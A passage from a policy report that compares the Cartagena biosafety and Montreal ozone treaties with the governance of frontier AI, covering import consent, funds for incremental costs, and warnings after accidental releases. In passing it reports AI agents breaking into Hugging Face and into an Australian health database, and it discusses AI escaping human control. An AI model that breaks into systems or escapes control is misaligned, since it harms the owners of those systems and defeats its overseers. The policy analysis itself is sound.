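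The protocol also promises developing countries help with training, technology and money, but their main gain was the right to refuse imports. Under the definitions this report uses for AI, that right is mostly protection from local harm, because it lets a government keep a product out but does not require the exporter to stop making it.

### How advance consent works

Suppose a Spanish company wants to sell genetically modified maize seed in Kenya for the first time. Under the protocol, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), the company must first send the Kenyan authorities a written notice describing the seed and its risks. Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline.

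If Kenya does not reply, that does not count as consent. Kenya can make the company carry out the risk assessment and pay for it, and it can change its decision later if new evidence appears. It can also refuse the seed without proving that it is dangerous, because the protocol allows a refusal when the science is uncertain, which matters most to a country with few scientists.

This procedure covers organisms to be released into the environment, such as seed. For grain that people will eat or process, a government that approves a modified crop at home must notify other governments through a shared database within 15 days. Importing countries then decide under their own laws whether to accept the grain, and the shipping documents must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

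A similar rule for AI would require a developer to send Kenya its safety tests before selling a new model there, and to wait for an answer. Kenya could charge the developer for checking them. The Brazilian Senate's bill already does some of this.

### What the protocol did not restrain

The protocol has 173 parties, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Of the six Miami Group members, only Uruguay has ratified it, in 2011, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified it, and Australia and the United States did neither.

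Parties have a general duty to develop modified organisms in a way that prevents or reduces risk. But the protocol does not let an importing country veto research or planting in other countries, and the biggest exporters are not parties. American farmers planted modified varieties on about a quarter of their maize land in 2000 and now plant them on more than 90%.

Refusing imports can also lead to a trade dispute. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization over its delays in approving modified crops. The panel ruled mostly against the EU in 2006 and decided it did not have to consider the protocol, because the complaining countries had not joined it. India could face a similar complaint if it required tests of American AI models.

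Importers have occasionally influenced what exporters grow. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat that buyers in Japan and Europe did not want. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat on condition that Brazil, its biggest wheat customer, agreed to import it. Argentina allowed general sale of the seed only in 2022, after Brazil had approved the flour. Brazil's leverage came more from its market and its own laws than from the protocol, but people hope that countries like Brazil could have this kind of influence over AI developers.

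Developing countries also wanted rules on who pays for damage, but negotiators postponed them. Governments adopted a supplementary protocol on liability in 2010. It took effect in 2018 and has 55 parties, including India and the United Arab Emirates but not Brazil, Kenya or South Africa. In 2025 the campaign group Third World Network was still urging governments not to block voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of newer organisms.

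### The ozone bargain

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but these chemicals destroy the ozone that shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

India and China did not join. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Indian officials thought the countries that had caused the problem should pay to fix it. They also worried about depending on foreign companies for CFC substitutes, much as India now worries about depending on American AI.

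China and India had leverage because they could undo other countries' CFC cuts. China had twelve CFC factories in 1989 and India had four. Pfluger cites a projection that growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would raise CFC production to twice its 1986 level, even if all four followed the 1987 rules.

Governments agreed on new terms in London in June 1990. The official text, UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), published by the UN's environment programme, offered developing countries a package:

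- Time: those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person a year could comply ten years late. The 1987 protocol already allowed this delay, and the amendment extended it to more chemicals.
- Money: a Multilateral Fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs" of complying, on top of other aid.
- Technology: the text tied developing countries' ability to comply to both the money and the transfer of substitutes. A country that did not get enough of either could report this, and it would not face the non-compliance procedure while the others considered its case.
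- Votes: tightening the limits by vote now required a majority of developing countries as well as a majority of the rest.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Bans on products such as refrigerators were to follow.

"Incremental costs" are the extra costs of the safer option. Suppose a factory in Pune spends $100 to make a refrigerator with CFCs and would spend $104 to make one with a substitute. The fund covers the $4, so India can give up CFCs and keep making refrigerators.

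The sums were small. Governments gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and allowed for up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly India and China. The extra money came to about four cents for each person in those two countries. Britain promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Another major contributor warned the meeting not to treat the arrangement as a precedent.

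The Indian and Chinese delegates in London said they would recommend the new terms to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and the fund has received more than $4 billion. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by around 2040.

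Governments used the same approach in 2016 for HFCs, coolants that warm the climate. Rich countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036, while a group including India and Saudi Arabia has until 2047, according to Dialogue Earth's *Coolants that warm earth on way out finally*.

### Fear was not enough

The ozone case supports the view that poorer countries put access first. China understood the danger but waited for the money before joining the treaty. Before it joined, a spokesman for its environment agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would keep producing the chemicals anyway.

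It also gives some support to the view that access leads to restraint. China's environment agency gained staff, training and authority by running the fund's projects, so it had its own reasons to want the phase-out to succeed. An AI safety institute that received money and computing power to test frontier models might similarly advocate for restraint within its government. But India's environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and Pfluger concludes that India joined to get the aid and avoid trade sanctions.

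The case gives much less reason to hope that countries without a technology will restrain those that have it. In 1990 rich countries, which made most of the CFCs, were asking India and China to accept limits. The deal combined access with limits that applied to the countries receiving money as well as to those paying. Kenya could not offer to stop training frontier AI models in a similar deal, because it does not train any.

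### Four conditions, checked against AI

| Condition | Modified crops | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Disputed | A measured hole in the ozone layer | Escapes and break-ins, but no catastrophe |
| A substitute | Conventional seed and grain | Other coolants | Older or better-tested models, for users |
| A border at which to refuse | Ports | Ports, plus limits on production | Weak for online services and downloads |
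| An exporter that needs something | Customers | Signatures | Customers in a few large markets |

Visible harm helped to produce the ozone treaty, but the Cartagena negotiators demanded protection before any harm was visible. AI is now somewhere between these two cases, since some governments asked for tests only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ozone loss was slow enough for countries to bargain for years and then take until 2010 to stop using CFCs, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might do its worst damage before governments could meet.

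Countries could afford both treaties because the restricted products had substitutes. An importer that refused modified maize could buy ordinary maize, and a refrigerator with a new coolant kept food just as cold. A hospital in Nairobi could likewise do without the newest AI model if an older, better-tested one read its scans nearly as well. The developer has no such substitute, because it is trying to sell greater capability. A fund could pay the incremental cost of tests, but a halt would cost whatever the next model would have been worth, which nobody knows.

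The payments would also have to be far larger if restraint meant giving up access. In the earlier invented example, a state that pressed for restraint alone lost 8.75% of a year's GDP. Covering that loss for India would take roughly $350 billion, more than a hundred times the target of the proposed Global Fund for AI. Asking for outside tests while keeping access would cost much less, so it is the closest AI equivalent to paying for the new coolant.

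Import controls are harder to enforce for AI than for maize. Customs officers can hold a ship and test the grain, but Kenyans can get around a block on a foreign model or download an open one. Governments have more control over the models they buy for their own hospitals and ministries. They can also stop a company from selling openly to businesses, which may be enough to make the company provide test results.

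Of the sources of leverage in the two treaties, the exporters' need for customers applies best to AI. OpenAI wants users in India, as Argentina wanted Brazilian buyers for its wheat, and large importers could act together with the EU, as they did at Cartagena. India has less leverage from signing a treaty than it had in 1990, because it is not close to building a frontier model that would undo an agreement between the United States and China. The Emirates is a partial exception, since developers could move training there to avoid limits elsewhere. Pfluger doubts that governments can repeat the ozone bargain without feasible payments and a believable threat of sanctions, and neither currently exists for AI.

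### When the danger starts elsewhere

The right to refuse imports protects a country when the danger arrives with the product. Suppose refusing a modified maize would cut the chance of its genes spreading into Kenya's own maize from 20% to 2%. But if an AI system in California has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance stays at about 3% after Kenya bans the model, unless the ban leads the developer to build its models differently. Kenyans would also lose any benefits from using it.

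In this respect AI is more like CFCs. No country could protect itself from ozone loss by refusing to import them, so the treaty had to limit production everywhere. But in 1990 the governments of the main producers wanted a treaty, and their chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Today the United States rejects global governance of AI, and its companies have no equally profitable alternative to more powerful models.

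The Cartagena Protocol also covers organisms that cross a border by accident. When a government learns of a release in its territory that is likely to cause significant harm, it must notify affected countries and immediately consult them about a response. A similar rule for AI would have required the US government to alert Australia once it knew that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian health database and was likely to cause significant harm. Warnings come after an escape, so they cannot replace safer development, but they would give other countries time to protect their systems. Governments could ask for such warnings as a condition of buying a model, without waiting for a treaty.
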